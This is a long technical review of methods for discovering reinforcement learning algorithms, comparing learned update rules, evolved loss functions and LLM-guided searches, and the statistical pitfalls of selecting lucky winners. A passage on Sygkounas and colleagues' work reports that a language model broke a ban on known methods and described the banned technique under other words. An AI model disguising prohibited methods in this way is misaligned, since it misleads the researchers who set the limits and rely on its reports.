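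LPG beat A2C, an older actor-critic method, on most of the training environments. A version of LPG that received an ordinary value estimate instead of developing its own did much worse. LPG agents outscored humans on 14 Atari games, but LPG did worse than A2C on Atari overall. Its Atari results improved as the team added training environments, which suggested that a larger and more varied set would help further.

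### Learned Policy Optimisation and its two-line formula

Lu and colleagues' Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO) keeps most of PPO and uses a neural network only for the penalty that discourages large policy changes. The penalty depends on the advantage A, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average, and on the ratio ρ between the action's new and old probabilities. The team built the network so that the penalty is never negative and is zero, with zero slope, when the policy doesn't change. A theorem then guarantees that, whatever weights the network learns, exact updates never make the policy worse and eventually make it optimal. Real agents only approximate those updates.

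The team started the network close to PPO's penalty and trained it with evolution strategies on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Agents trained with LPO beat PPO agents on most of the other robots without retuning.

Because the penalty depends on only two quantities, the researchers could plot it and look at its shape. They picked out two features and wrote a formula with the same features, called Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO):

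- If A ≥ 0, the penalty is the larger of 0 and (ρ − 1)A − 2 tanh((ρ − 1)A/2).
- If A < 0, it is the larger of 0 and A log ρ − 0.6 tanh(A log ρ/0.6).

With its common limit of 0.2, PPO stops encouraging a good action once the action is 1.2 times as likely as before. Under DPO's formula, an action with an advantage of 1 is still encouraged at 94% of full strength when it is 1.5 times as likely. For an unusually high advantage of 4, which may be an error by the critic, the encouragement falls to 7% of full strength by the time the action is twice as likely. PPO also stops discouraging a bad action once its probability has fallen by a fifth. For an advantage of −1, DPO continues until the probability is about 56% of the old value and then pushes it back up, which keeps the agent from abandoning actions that look bad early on.

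DPO, a formula that people can read, matched the LPO network's performance across the simulated robots. The network's penalty also had sharp spikes near ρ = 1, but adding them to the formula didn't help, so the team concluded that the spikes were mostly artifacts.

### DiscoRL

DiscoRL applies the idea behind LPG at a much larger scale. Google DeepMind published it in *Nature* in 2025, and Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, summarize the method. As in LPG, the agent makes predictions with no preset meaning. Some depend only on what the agent observes, and others also depend on the action it might take. A second network, the meta-network, reads the agent's outputs and rewards over a stretch of experience and produces targets for the policy and for these predictions. The agent's loss is

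L = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux

Here π is the policy, y and z are the two kinds of prediction, and a hat marks the meta-network's target. D measures the distance between an output and its target. L_aux covers the Q-value and one other prediction, both of which, unlike y and z, have meanings fixed by people.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so the first agents learn from meaningless targets. Many agents train in parallel, each in its own environment but all with the same meta-network. After some updates, the computer measures how well each agent performs, calculates its meta-gradient, and uses the average of these gradients to adjust the meta-network. Afterwards, the meta-network's weights stay fixed, and anyone can use the network to train new agents from scratch.

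The team produced two rules, named after the number of environments in their training. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper, gives these figures:

| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 57 Atari games | Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30 |
| Agents in parallel | 128 | 206 |
| Compute | 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours | 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours |
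| Atari score | 13.86 | about the same |
| Crafter (a survival game) | competitive | human level |

The rule scored 13.86 on Atari, higher than every published rule designed by people, including MuZero, which plans ahead with a learned model of the game. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. New agents started untrained, but the rule had developed on these same 57 games, so this result doesn't test it on new ones.

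The transfer results are therefore more informative. Disco57 beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. On NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, it would have placed third in a 2021 competition, without the game-specific help that entrants often use. Disco103 did better than Disco57 on every benchmark except Atari, where they were about equal. Part of that gain is unsurprising, because Disco103 was also trained on ProcGen and the 3D tasks of DMLab-30. But it also did better on Crafter, NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which neither rule was trained on, and came close to MuZero on Sokoban.

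Oh, Kemaev and colleagues conclude that the rules improve with more numerous, varied and complex environments. Comparing the two rules supports this, but Disco103 also used nearly twice the compute (about 123,000 core-hours against 66,000), so variety may not account for the whole difference.

The best Atari rule emerged after about 600 million steps per game, as much experience as three ordinary full-length training runs. That is a small effort compared with the years people have spent on Atari algorithms. However, the figure covers only the successful discovery run, not the work people did to design the agents, the form of the loss and the training method.

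The free predictions often spiked shortly before large rewards, and they contained information about how varied the agent's future actions would be. They also responded to different parts of the screen than the policy and Q-values did, so they were not just copies of either. When the researchers altered the predictions for later steps, the targets for earlier steps changed. The meta-network had thus learned to build targets partly from the agent's own later predictions, as DQN does when it computes its target Y.

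### Disco103 outside its original setup

DeepMind released Disco103, and other researchers have tested it at smaller scales. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, compared it with DQN on six tasks. Gaspard also ran the discovery procedure from random weights, using 16 artificial games generated by random neural networks. The table gives the mean return of five agents per method:

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
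|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN did better than Disco103 on four of the six tasks. This doesn't contradict the *Nature* results, because Gaspard used small networks, fed them the console's memory instead of images, and stopped after 4 million decisions per agent. But it shows that Disco103's advantage depends on conditions like those in which DeepMind developed and tested it. Someone with a small budget might do just as well with DQN.

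GREMLIN beat the untrained rule on all 26 games in Gaspard's tests but lost to DQN on all six tasks in the table. The discovery run used about 616 GPU-hours and roughly 1/150 of the experience Disco57 needed. The procedure therefore works with modest compute and experience, but nobody has shown that it can produce a competitive rule at that scale.

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested Disco103 on tasks with two or more learning agents, which its training had not included. In a cooking game, agents trained with a multi-agent version of PPO scored 18.5 with their usual partner but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. In a short navigation task, though, a Disco103 agent's team improved while the agent itself got slightly worse. The researchers measured the agent's own change by pairing it with the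 original, untrained version of its partner.

### Networks, formulas and language models compared

Goldie and colleagues compared several ways to obtain a learning rule:

- In black-box learning, the outer loop trains a neural network, with meta-gradients for LPG and evolution strategies for everything else.
- In distillation, a new network learns to copy the outputs of the trained one. The copy has either the same size or layers half as wide.
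- In symbolic distillation, an evolutionary search looks for a formula that matches the trained network's outputs.
- In LLM proposal, a language model (OpenAI's o3-mini) suggests new versions of a known algorithm after seeing how earlier ones scored.

They applied these methods to LPO's penalty, to LPG and to learned optimizers. One of these optimizers, OPEN, takes in many signals besides the gradient, such as how far training has progressed and whether a neuron has stopped responding. They trained most of the rules on either Ant or four simplified Atari games from the MinAtar collection. The tests also included other robots, CartPole and a version of Crafter.

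| Learned part | Best on training environments | Best on new environments |
|---|---|---|
| LPO's penalty | black-box learning and distillation | LLM proposal |
| Simple optimizer | LLM proposal | LLM proposal |
| OPEN without memory | black-box learning and same-size distillation | black-box learning and same-size distillation |
| OPEN with memory | black-box learning | LLM proposal |
| LPG | not compared | distillation, by a small margin |

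The language model's rules carried over well to new environments mainly because they stayed close to the algorithms they started from. Its version of OPEN with memory was nearly identical to Adam, a standard optimizer. The tests also favored these rules, because Goldie and colleagues tuned the starting algorithm's learning rate separately for each environment, including the new ones. The method needs a known algorithm to start from, so the team could not use it for LPG.

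On OPEN without memory, the language model and symbolic distillation both failed badly. The language model could not make good use of so many inputs, even with a description of each. This may reflect a weakness of o3-mini more than of language models in general, because GPT-5.2 has since written complete update rules for Sygkounas and colleagues. Symbolic distillation has a more basic problem, which is that the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, and a formula for LPG that went back 20 steps would have more than 380 input variables.

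Goldie and colleagues summarize the practical differences as follows:

| | Black-box learning | Distillation, same size | Distillation, half width | Symbolic distillation | LLM proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience needed | a lot | none extra | none extra | none extra | little |
| Speed of training the rule | slow | slow | medium | medium to slow | fast |
| Speed of the finished rule | slow | slow | medium | fast | fast |
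| Ease of reading the rule | poor | poor | poor | medium | good |
| Scalability | best | good | good | poor | medium |

"None extra" means no experience beyond what the original network needed, because the copies learn from made-up inputs. The readability ratings are the researchers' own judgments.

To save compute, the team learned each rule only once, then tested it with 16 random seeds. This shows how much agents vary under one rule, but not whether a second attempt would have found a rule of similar quality, so small gaps between methods mean little. The team also left out regularized evolution because it takes too much compute, so the comparison doesn't show how it ranks. Symbolic distillation is a poor stand-in because it selects formulas for how well they imitate a network, not for how well they train agents.

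### Reading a rule or testing it

The strongest learned rule so far, Disco103, is also among the hardest to understand. For example, DQNReg's formula alone shows that the penalty per step hardly matters when rewards are large. Luo (2026) needed 1,008 training runs to study how Disco103 depends on the size of rewards in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*.

The runs tested a memory inside Disco103 that persists from one update to the next. In Catch, a simple game about catching a falling ball, agents learned well with rewards from a thousandth to a thousand times the normal size. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, they learned well only with rewards of normal size or larger. The memory therefore helps agents learn from small rewards in Catch, but in a simplified version of Breakout the reset made no such difference. Experiments like these must be repeated for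 each kind of environment because no formula gives a general answer.

When a learned rule can't be read, it is also easy to credit the rule for a good result that has another cause. When Luo reversed the controls of Catch halfway through training, Disco103 agents recovered much better than DQN agents, but DQN had a larger replay buffer, which kept more experience from before the reversal. With buffers of equal capacity, DQN recovered slightly better.

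The method that turned LPO into DPO is unlikely to work on Disco103. Lu and colleagues could plot a penalty that depended on two quantities, whereas Disco103 sets targets for hundreds of predictions and carries a memory throughout training. LPO suggests a partial remedy, which is to build a network so that certain properties hold whatever its weights are, but people have to know in advance which properties they want. The algebra of DQNReg revealed a problem that nobody had been looking for, which is that an agent far from its goal can do better by stepping into lava. People would find a similar flaw in Disco103 only if they happened to train an agent in an environment that exposed it.

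## Does starting from known algorithms help?

There is strong evidence that starting from a known algorithm speeds up the search, and within a fixed budget the final algorithm is usually better too. How easy the final algorithm is to read depends at least as much on human editing as on the starting point. Starting from a known algorithm probably makes the result less original, though a random start doesn't guarantee originality.

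### Faster search

In 2021, Co-Reyes and colleagues compared searches that started from entirely random programs with searches that started from DQN. In the DQN searches, DQN's loss function filled the first seven of up to 20 operation nodes in each initial program, and the rest were random. Mutations could change those seven nodes too, so the search could replace DQN completely if another loss scored better.

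Both searches used the same training environments, CartPole and four MiniGrid tasks involving keys, locked doors, moving obstacles and a walk through four rooms. Over 10 random seeds, the search that started from DQN improved faster and reached a final training score 40% higher than the search that started from random programs.

A random start is slow because good programs are rare. When Chen and colleagues generated over 2 million random optimizers and tested them on a task that needed little compute, the best was still far worse than AdamW, a standard human-designed optimizer. Searching for reinforcement learning algorithms this way is probably harder still. Most MiniGrid tasks give no reward until the agent finishes, so an algorithm that is slightly better than the others may still score zero, and selection can't favor it. The first cycle of a search that starts from DQN already includes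 programs that can learn.

DQN was the only starting algorithm the team tried in the 2021 comparison, so the result doesn't show whether Double DQN would have been better or a much worse algorithm almost as good. The 40% is the difference between the two searches' training scores. It doesn't measure improvement over DQN or performance in held-out environments. The scores had not levelled off when the searches ended, so the search from a random start might have caught up with more time.

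A search also needs a lot of compute even when it starts from a good algorithm. In the search that found the optimizer Lion, the first population consisted entirely of AdamW, yet each run still had to train networks with 20,000 to 30,000 programs. Goldie and colleagues cite this as a sign of how inefficient such searches are even with a known start. Results varied so much between runs that Chen and colleagues ran five searches and then another round from the best program so far. This took about 3,000 TPU-days in total, ten times as much compute as one search.

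### A better final algorithm

The clearest recent test comes from RLDiscover, the search in which a language model edits five parts of a working algorithm. Li, Ge and colleagues first ran it from their own version of SAC. They then repeated the search on nine simulated walking and running tasks, starting from two open-source versions of SAC. All the versions used the same network size and settings, so this is a test of better code for one algorithm and not of a different algorithm. The table gives average returns over three random seeds:

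| Task | Team's own SAC | After evolution | Gain | Open-source SAC | After evolution | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-run | 302 | 647 | 114.0% | 713 | 856 | 20.0% |
| Walker-walk | 680 | 971 | 42.9% | 968 | 973 | 0.5% |
| Walker-run | 488 | 586 | 20.1% | 753 | 773 | 2.6% |
| Quadruped-walk | 932 | 940 | 0.9% | 925 | 941 | 1.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,094 | 9,054 | 77.7% | 11,002 | 11,065 | 0.6% |
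| Hopper | 2,475 | 2,781 | 12.4% | 2,361 | 2,833 | 20.0% |
| Walker2d | 3,883 | 5,430 | 39.8% | 4,672 | 4,690 | 0.4% |
| Humanoid | 4,999 | 5,281 | 5.6% | 5,166 | 5,644 | 9.3% |
| Ant | 3,733 | 3,786 | 1.4% | 4,075 | 5,189 | 27.3% |

The median gain on these tasks was 20.1% when the search started from the team's own code and 2.6% when it started from the open-source code. But starting from the open-source code led to a higher final return on eight of the nine tasks, with a difference of 0.2% or less on walker-walk and quadruped-walk. A small percentage gain can therefore accompany a better final algorithm.

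On four tasks (cheetah-run, walker-run, HalfCheetah and Ant), the unevolved open-source code scored higher than the program evolved from the team's own code. Evolution closed 84% of the gap on cheetah-run, 67% on HalfCheetah, 37% on walker-run and 16% on Ant. For these tasks, downloading the open-source code would have produced a better agent than spending about 87 GPU-hours evolving the team's code.

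Percentage gains therefore depend heavily on how weak the starting algorithm was. The team found a similar pattern when they compared six versions of their search method, all starting from their own code. On cheetah-run and HalfCheetah, where that code was weak, even the worst version raised fitness by 0.25 and 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a driving task and a drawer-opening task, where the code was already close to the maximum, the worst version gained only 0.051 and 0.012. A large gain may thus reflect the room for improvement more than the quality of the search.

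The small gains from the open-source code are also hard to measure. Six of the nine, including the 20% gains on cheetah-run and Hopper, are smaller than the combined spread between random seeds. All nine are positive, so evolution probably helped a little on average, but the individual figures are imprecise.

Walker2d is the only task where starting from the team's own code led to the better final program. The team had continued that search after its first result, raising the program's fitness from 0.760 to 0.905. The program evolved from the open-source code scored 0.782, which is higher than the first result. The exception may therefore come from the extra search rather than from any advantage of starting with weaker code.

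### Why Ant gained more from the stronger start

Ant is an exception to the overall pattern, with a gain of 1.4% when starting from the team's own code and 27.3% when starting from the open-source code. To find out why, Li, Ge and colleagues examined the program evolved from their own code. Three of its five parts were unchanged, and it was the only winning SAC program that still used the ordinary squared error for the critic. They concluded that the search had not explored enough and that Ant agents could still improve.

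The second search supports this because it found a much better program, but it doesn't show that the stronger start caused the larger gain. The open-source code was only 9% better than the team's own on Ant, and the comparison uses only one final program from each start. If the first search had happened to try a robust loss at the right moment, its gain might have been much larger. Repeating both searches several times would show how much of the difference was due to luck.

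### Lion: a gain from a strong start

AdamW was already the usual choice for training large networks, so Lion is a good test of whether search can improve on a strong start. For each weight in a network, AdamW keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second to decide how far to move the weight. Lion keeps only one running average, m. If g is the current gradient, Lion computes

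u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

and then updates the average to 0.99m + 0.01g. The sign is +1 or −1, so Lion moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradients only to choose the direction. (Like AdamW, it also shrinks each weight slightly at every step.) Suppose m = −0.01 and g = 0.2. Then 0.9m + 0.1g = 0.011, and u = +1. With g = 20, u would still be +1, so one huge gradient can't cause a huge step.

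On ImageNet, Lion raised the accuracy of one image model from 75.5% to 77.4%. With stronger data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images, the model's gain shrank to 0.65 percentage points. The gain for ResNet-50, an older kind of network, was 0.11 points. Lion also uses less memory, so the first model needed 8 chips instead of 16. On some large language and image-text datasets, Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between Lion and AdamW.

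The team also ran a search that could change only AdamW's constants and gave it four times the compute. The full search, which could also change the formula, still reached clearly higher fitness, so its improvement came from more than tuning. Starting from a strong algorithm can therefore leave room for useful changes, although RLDiscover found few in SAC.

### Language models need a good start too

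Goldie and colleagues conclude that a language model can find effective algorithms with few tests, provided it starts from a good one. In their experiments with OPEN, the learned optimizer that takes in many signals, the language model's versions failed badly when it started from plain gradient descent. Its version did best on new environments when it started from Adam, a better optimizer and the basis of AdamW.

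The comparison is confounded because the version that started from Adam could also use memory. Its result was nearly identical to Adam, and later attempts to use more of OPEN's signals made it much worse. The experiment shows that starting from a good algorithm protects against bad results, but it gives little evidence that the language model can build on that algorithm.

Requiring a starting formula also limits what a method can search for. This requirement ruled out Learned Policy Gradient, whose predictions have no preset meaning, because there is no practical starting formula in the literature for updating those predictions.

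### Readability

Co-Reyes and colleagues write that building in existing knowledge can make the learned algorithm more interpretable. They didn't measure this, but it makes sense, because someone who already understands DQN only has to understand what changed, which in DQNReg is a single added term. Li, Ge and colleagues made the same kind of comparison and saw that most of their Ant program was unchanged.

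Starting from a known algorithm doesn't guarantee an interpretable result, though. In the 2021 study, four searches that started from DQN reached the top score, and two of them found losses that were hard to interpret. A search from a random start produced DQN's own loss, which is as readable as any result in that study.

Lion owes much of its simplicity to people. After the computer had removed all the code that had no effect, the program found by the search still had 12 statements, including an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine. People then reduced it to six, compared with nine in the AdamW program that started the search. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, describes Lion as compact and easier to analyze than a large learned network.

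Chen and colleagues simplified the rest. They deleted the hyperbolic cosine because the next training step overwrote its result, and the arcsine because performance didn't drop without it. Another part of the program divided a number by the square root of its own square, which is just a long way to compute its sign. The program also updated its running average v in two stages. With rounded constants, they were

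c = 0.1g + 0.9v

new v = −0.1g + 1.1c

Substituting the first line into the second gives 0.01g + 0.99v, so a single average gives the same result. Starting from a known algorithm made this work easier because the researchers could recognize AdamW's structure in the program, but they still had to do the algebra.

### Originality

The main argument against starting from a known algorithm is that the search tends to stay near it. DQNReg makes the same updates that DQN would make if the rewards were slightly lower, and DQNClipped behaves exactly like DQN in about 95% of updates. Co-Reyes and colleagues acknowledge that a random start is less biased and might uncover algorithms very different from existing ones.

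The search had enough time to move far from DQN. A program stays in the population for 300 cycles, so over 20,000 cycles any line of descent from the first population has at least 66 generations. With one node changed per generation, that is enough to replace all 20 nodes three times. The obstacle is selection, because a path from DQN to a completely different kind of loss probably passes through many programs that learn worse than DQN, and those programs lose their tournaments. Spare nodes can hold a few unfinished changes that don't yet affect the loss, but a new idea has to work fairly well as soon as it does. The search generates a completely random program in one cycle out of 20, but such a program has little chance against good DQN variants.

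Lion also shows the influence of its starting point. The program the search returned still divided by the square root of a squared quantity, as AdamW does. The important change was that it squared the averaged gradient itself, so dividing the averaged gradient by the root left only its sign. Chen and colleagues name signSGD, a hand-designed optimizer from 2018, as Lion's nearest relative, though Lion updates its running average differently. The same project also found programs resembling two other known optimizers, AdaGrad and AdaBelief.

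However, a random start can produce something even less original, as when the 2021 search from random programs rediscovered DQN's loss. A random start removes prior knowledge only from the first population, and the language used in that search still contained DQN's components. A search that starts from DQN doesn't have to rediscover it and can use its compute to explore other algorithms.

DiscoRL is the best evidence that a search can succeed without starting from a known algorithm. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues started its meta-network as a random update rule, and it became one of the strongest rules available. A random start hinders a neural network less than it hinders a program, because meta-gradients can be used to improve even a poor rule.

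People chose the form of DiscoRL's loss and some of its predictions, and its success doesn't show that starting from a random meta-network was an advantage. To test that, someone could train a second meta-network to imitate a known rule, continue training it with the same compute DiscoRL used, and compare how well the two final rules perform and how far each differs from existing algorithms.

### Can a language model start from scratch?

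In a search with random mutations, experimenters can exclude known algorithms by leaving them out of the first population. This doesn't work when a language model writes the programs, because its training data contain papers and code for DQN, PPO, SAC and their variants. Even if the search starts from an empty file, the model can write a version of an algorithm it has seen. Goldie and colleagues give the training data's good coverage of gradient-based optimization as one reason the model succeeded with a simple optimizer.

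RLDiscover's two sets of searches suggest that this knowledge influences which ideas appear more than the starting code does. The winners from both starts included value targets that blend two Q-values and losses that limit the effect of large errors. Li, Ge and colleagues take this overlap as a sign that the changes improve SAC itself rather than repair one version of its code, but it could also be because both sets of searches used the same language model.

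One way to push a model away from the methods it knows is to forbid them. In their prompt for new algorithms, Sygkounas and colleagues banned the core of DQN, PPO and SAC, as well as imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy a teacher's actions.

The ban did not remove the advantage of prior knowledge, because the language model used other known methods instead. One of the two best rules, CG-FPD, broke the ban by using a cross-entropy planner. It also trains the policy to copy the planner's actions, which is very close to imitation learning.

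The prompt also told the model to avoid the names and terminology of existing algorithms. This can make a known method look new, because a model can use the method and describe it in other words. CG-FPD stands for "Confidence-Guided Forward Policy Distillation" in the paper's main text, but in the appendix the first words are "Cross-Entropy Guided", which names the banned method. To enforce a ban, someone has to check what the code computes.

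The experiment also can't show how much the ban hurt performance, because Sygkounas and colleagues did not run the same search without it. SAC's large lead on two running robots suggests that the forbidden mechanisms are valuable there, but nobody knows whether the language model would have used them well.

A better test of originality would use an algorithm published after the language model's training cutoff. Researchers could give the model the same environments and earlier algorithms that the inventors had, and see whether the search finds the new algorithm or another that is as good and as different from its predecessors. The model would still start with a great deal of knowledge, as the inventors did.

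## How much of a reported gain is real?

A search tests many candidates, and researchers report the one with the highest score. Selecting a candidate this way makes its score overstate how well it performs. The winner may also work well only in the environments used in the search, or a much simpler search might have found something equally good. Each problem has a known remedy, but researchers have applied these remedies unevenly in published searches.

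### Choosing the luckiest candidate

Suppose a search tests 100 equally good candidates. Each would average 50 points over many training runs, but single runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of 10. If each candidate gets one run, the highest score will be about 75, because the highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The search would then report a 25-point gain even though no candidate is better than the others. Averaging three runs per candidate divides the noise by √3, which reduces the false gain to about 14.5 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take 25 runs per candidate.

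Rerunning only the winner takes much less compute. The new runs weren't used to choose the winner, so their average is a fair estimate, about 50 in this example.

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If quality and luck both follow normal distributions, the genuine share of its lead over the average candidate is, on average,

V / (V + N/k)

where V is the variance in true quality between candidates, N is the variance between runs of the same candidate, and k is the number of runs each candidate gets. If V equals N, half of the lead is real with one run each and three quarters with three. Late in a search, when most candidates are close variants of one program, V is small and luck decides more.

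*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) measured this effect in searches for agent designs. Each design answers questions from the AIME mathematics competition through a fixed series of calls to a small language model. One search used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system for LLM-guided evolution. Another asked a language model for 50 separate designs and kept the best. Both searches scored each design three times on the 30 questions of the 2024 competition.

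The winning designs were more than 10 percentage points less accurate on the 2025 questions. The later competition may be harder, but a majority vote over several answers, a simple design that no search had selected, lost only about 5 points. Luck can account for the difference. The team estimates that it takes more than 60 repetitions to reduce the standard deviation of such a score to half a point, so with three repetitions it is about 2.2 points. The best of 50 equally good designs would then score about 5 points above its true accuracy.

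When Gideoni and colleagues retested the winners ten times, ShinkaEvolve's design beat the one from simple sampling with a probability of 0.49, and neither was better than the majority vote. They then modified the sampling search to give the top fifth of designs extra tests before choosing a winner. This takes about half the resources of testing every design thoroughly, and it produced a design about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

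### RLDiscover's gains and their spread

The same reinforcement learning algorithm can score very differently from one training run to the next. In RLDiscover, Li and colleagues' LLM-guided search, the winning program for a task called pick-place scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 under three random seeds. Its average of 965, compared with 7 for the starting algorithm, comes almost entirely from one run. Li and colleagues say that in such cases the search has found "a solution that sometimes trains".

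The program was the best of five finalists, each trained three times. If each finalist had a 10% chance of solving the task in any run, the chance of at least one success in the 15 runs would be 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%, and the search would pick a finalist that had succeeded. A result like the published one is therefore quite likely even if the winning program fails 90% of the time.

This kind of luck can affect the published scores if they don't come from fresh runs of the winners. A general note in the paper describes the scores as independent re-evaluations, but the detailed list of re-evaluations covers only 17 of the 26 task-algorithm combinations. It omits all five robot-arm tasks (including pick-place), the three driving tasks and SAC on Ant. For those nine combinations, the published scores may be the same ones used to pick the winner.

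Li and colleagues reran nine of the winning PPO and DQN programs, and the scores changed modestly. Seven fell, by 0.001 to 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two rose. A drop of 0.071 is small compared with PPO's gain on Hopper (0.40), but it would cancel the gain on Walker2d (0.07). The reruns used the same three seeds as the selection runs. The scores still changed, so the seeds don't fix everything that happens in training, but some of the original luck may have carried over.

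The staged evaluation helps keep the effect small. If the team had trained 230 equally good programs three times each and reported the best score, that score would be about 1.6 standard deviations too high. Choosing among five finalists in the same way adds only about 0.67 standard deviations.

The next table compares gains with the combined spread, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard deviations. With three runs on each side, a gain has to be about twice this spread to pass a standard significance test.

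| Task and algorithm | Before | After | Gain | Gain ÷ spread | Fresh runs listed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk, SAC | 680 | 971 | 43% | 7.1 | yes |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 1,724 | 4,234 | 146% | 7.1 | yes |
| Walker2d, SAC | 3,883 | 5,430 | 40% | 2.9 | yes |
| Drawer-open, SAC | 3,177 | 4,621 | 45% | 1.2 | no |
| Push, SAC | 5 | 1,825 | 363-fold | 1.0 | no |
| Peg insertion, SAC | 1,152 | 3,076 | 167% | 0.7 | no |
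| Pick-place, SAC | 7 | 965 | 141-fold | 0.7 | no |
| Hopper, SAC | 2,475 | 2,781 | 12% | 0.3 | yes |
| Ant, SAC | 3,733 | 3,786 | 1.4% | 0.05 | no |

The largest gains are among the least certain. On peg insertion, the starting algorithm solved the task in one run out of three and the evolved program in two out of three, so the 167% gain comes down to a single extra success. The 363-fold gain on the pushing task mostly reflects how close the starting score was to zero. If the starting algorithm had scored 10 instead of 5, it would still have failed completely, but the same evolved program would have shown a 183-fold gain. Expressing both scores as percentages of 4,500, the team's upper reference score, is more informative. The average rose from 0.1% to 41%, and the median of the three evolved runs was 17%.

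Across all 26 combinations, the gain is larger than the combined spread in 15 and more than twice the spread in seven. MountainCar is also a clear success, because in ten runs the starting algorithm never reached the goal and the evolved program reached it eight times. The overall pattern is stronger evidence than most of the individual results, since all 17 combinations with fresh runs improved. If evolution had no effect, that would happen by luck only once in about 131,000 tries. So RLDiscover's programs are generally better than the algorithms they started from, but in most cases three runs are too few to estimate by how much.

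A search can also benefit from luck within a single training run. Sygkounas and colleagues, whose language model wrote complete update rules, tested each agent every 5,000 steps and used its best result as the fitness. This favors unstable rules. If two rules both average 200 but their test results have standard deviations of 10 and 50 points, the best of 100 independent tests will be about 225 for the steadier rule and 325 for the more erratic one. For the final comparison, the team retested each run's best agent over 100 new episodes. This removes the luck of the original test episodes but still measures each rule at its best point in training. An evolved rule came first in three environments, but the lead exceeded the combined spread only on Swimmer (153 points against 46). On LunarLander and MountainCar, the lead was about half the spread.

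### Fitting the training environments

An algorithm may work only in the environments used to evolve it, and rerunning it there with new random seeds won't reveal this. The 2021 search on CartPole alone, for example, produced an algorithm with no discount factor that still reached the maximum score, and it would have reached that score with any number of seeds. Tests in held-out environments can find such flaws, but an environment stops being held out once someone uses its scores to make a choice, such as tuning a constant or deciding which part of an algorithm to delete.

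Most benchmarks for AI research agents score an algorithm on the same datasets the agent used to develop it, according to Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*. Their alternative, DiscoGen, generates tasks with separate development and test parts. In one task, an agent writes a loss function and a network for a reinforcement learning algorithm, and can run experiments on Ant and on the game Freeway. DiscoGen then uses the submitted code to train new reinforcement learning agents on Pusher, a robot-arm task, and Craftax, a survival game. It creates the test files only after the submission and rebuilds everything except the parts the agent was allowed to edit, so the agent can't tune its algorithm to the test or tamper with the scoring.

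DiscoGen covers 14 areas of machine learning, including image classification, language modeling and several kinds of reinforcement learning. Each generated task specifies which datasets are for development and which are for testing, which parts of the program the agent can edit, and whether those parts start empty or contain a standard algorithm. With four datasets, there are 50 ways to assign each one to development, testing or neither, if at least one is used for development and at least one for testing. Combining choices like these gives about 99 billion possible tasks. That number exaggerates the variety, because 98% of the tasks belong to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the area with the most datasets. Goldie and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the area first and then a task within it.

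DiscoBench is a fixed selection of these tasks for comparing agents. The team tested three open-weight language models on it, with a 24-hour limit on each attempt. When the agent had to write one part of an algorithm, between 55% and 71% of attempts produced working code. When it had to write every editable part, between 18% and 41% did. Some programs failed because they hard-coded the dimensions of the development data, which is an extreme case of fitting the training environments.

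To separate quality from reliability, the team also let each model continue until it had three working algorithms per task, leaving out a few tasks that were too hard or expensive. They rated the results with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. The ratings imply these chances that the standard human-designed algorithm beats the agent's:

| Language model | On development datasets | On test datasets |
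|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 71% |
| Devstral 2 | 63% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 75% | 82% |

DeepSeek's algorithms were almost as good as the standard ones on the datasets it could experiment with, but clearly worse on new datasets. All three models date from 2025 and are far behind the best available now, so the scores don't show what current agents can do. The gap between development and test results is still a reason to be wary of any benchmark that reports only development results, because a better agent can also fit its development data more closely.

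An agent seems to do better when its instructions are based on more varied tasks. Goldie and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 revise the DeepSeek agent's instructions 30 times, based on how the agent's algorithms did. The 30 revisions used 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks, depending on the version of the experiment. The agent's Elo score on test datasets rose steadily with the number of tasks, from 965 to 1,067 in areas that the revisions had covered and from 983 to 1,024 in areas they had not. The second increase is small enough that it could be due to chance. Scores on the development datasets showed no such trend, so the improvement would not have been visible without separate test datasets. The instructions based on a single task were mostly about raising the score in the game Breakout, while those based on 30 tasks gave general advice about machine learning.

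Transfer tests also provide some of the best evidence for evolved algorithms. A program that won through lucky runs on one task is no more likely than any other to be lucky on a new one, so lucky selection can't explain gains on new tasks. Three of the four RLDiscover programs that Li and colleagues tried on new tasks usually beat the standard algorithm, and the best one, evolved on the simulated humanoid, raised fitness by an average of 0.157. The comparison was with the team's own version of SAC, which was weak on several of these tasks, so part of the gain may come from repairing that code.

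### Would simple sampling have done as well?

A gain can be real and hold up on new tasks even if the search method contributed little to it. The language model's knowledge, the instructions, the starting program and the range of allowed solutions all contribute. To find out what evolution adds, researchers have to keep these fixed and replace evolution with a simpler method.

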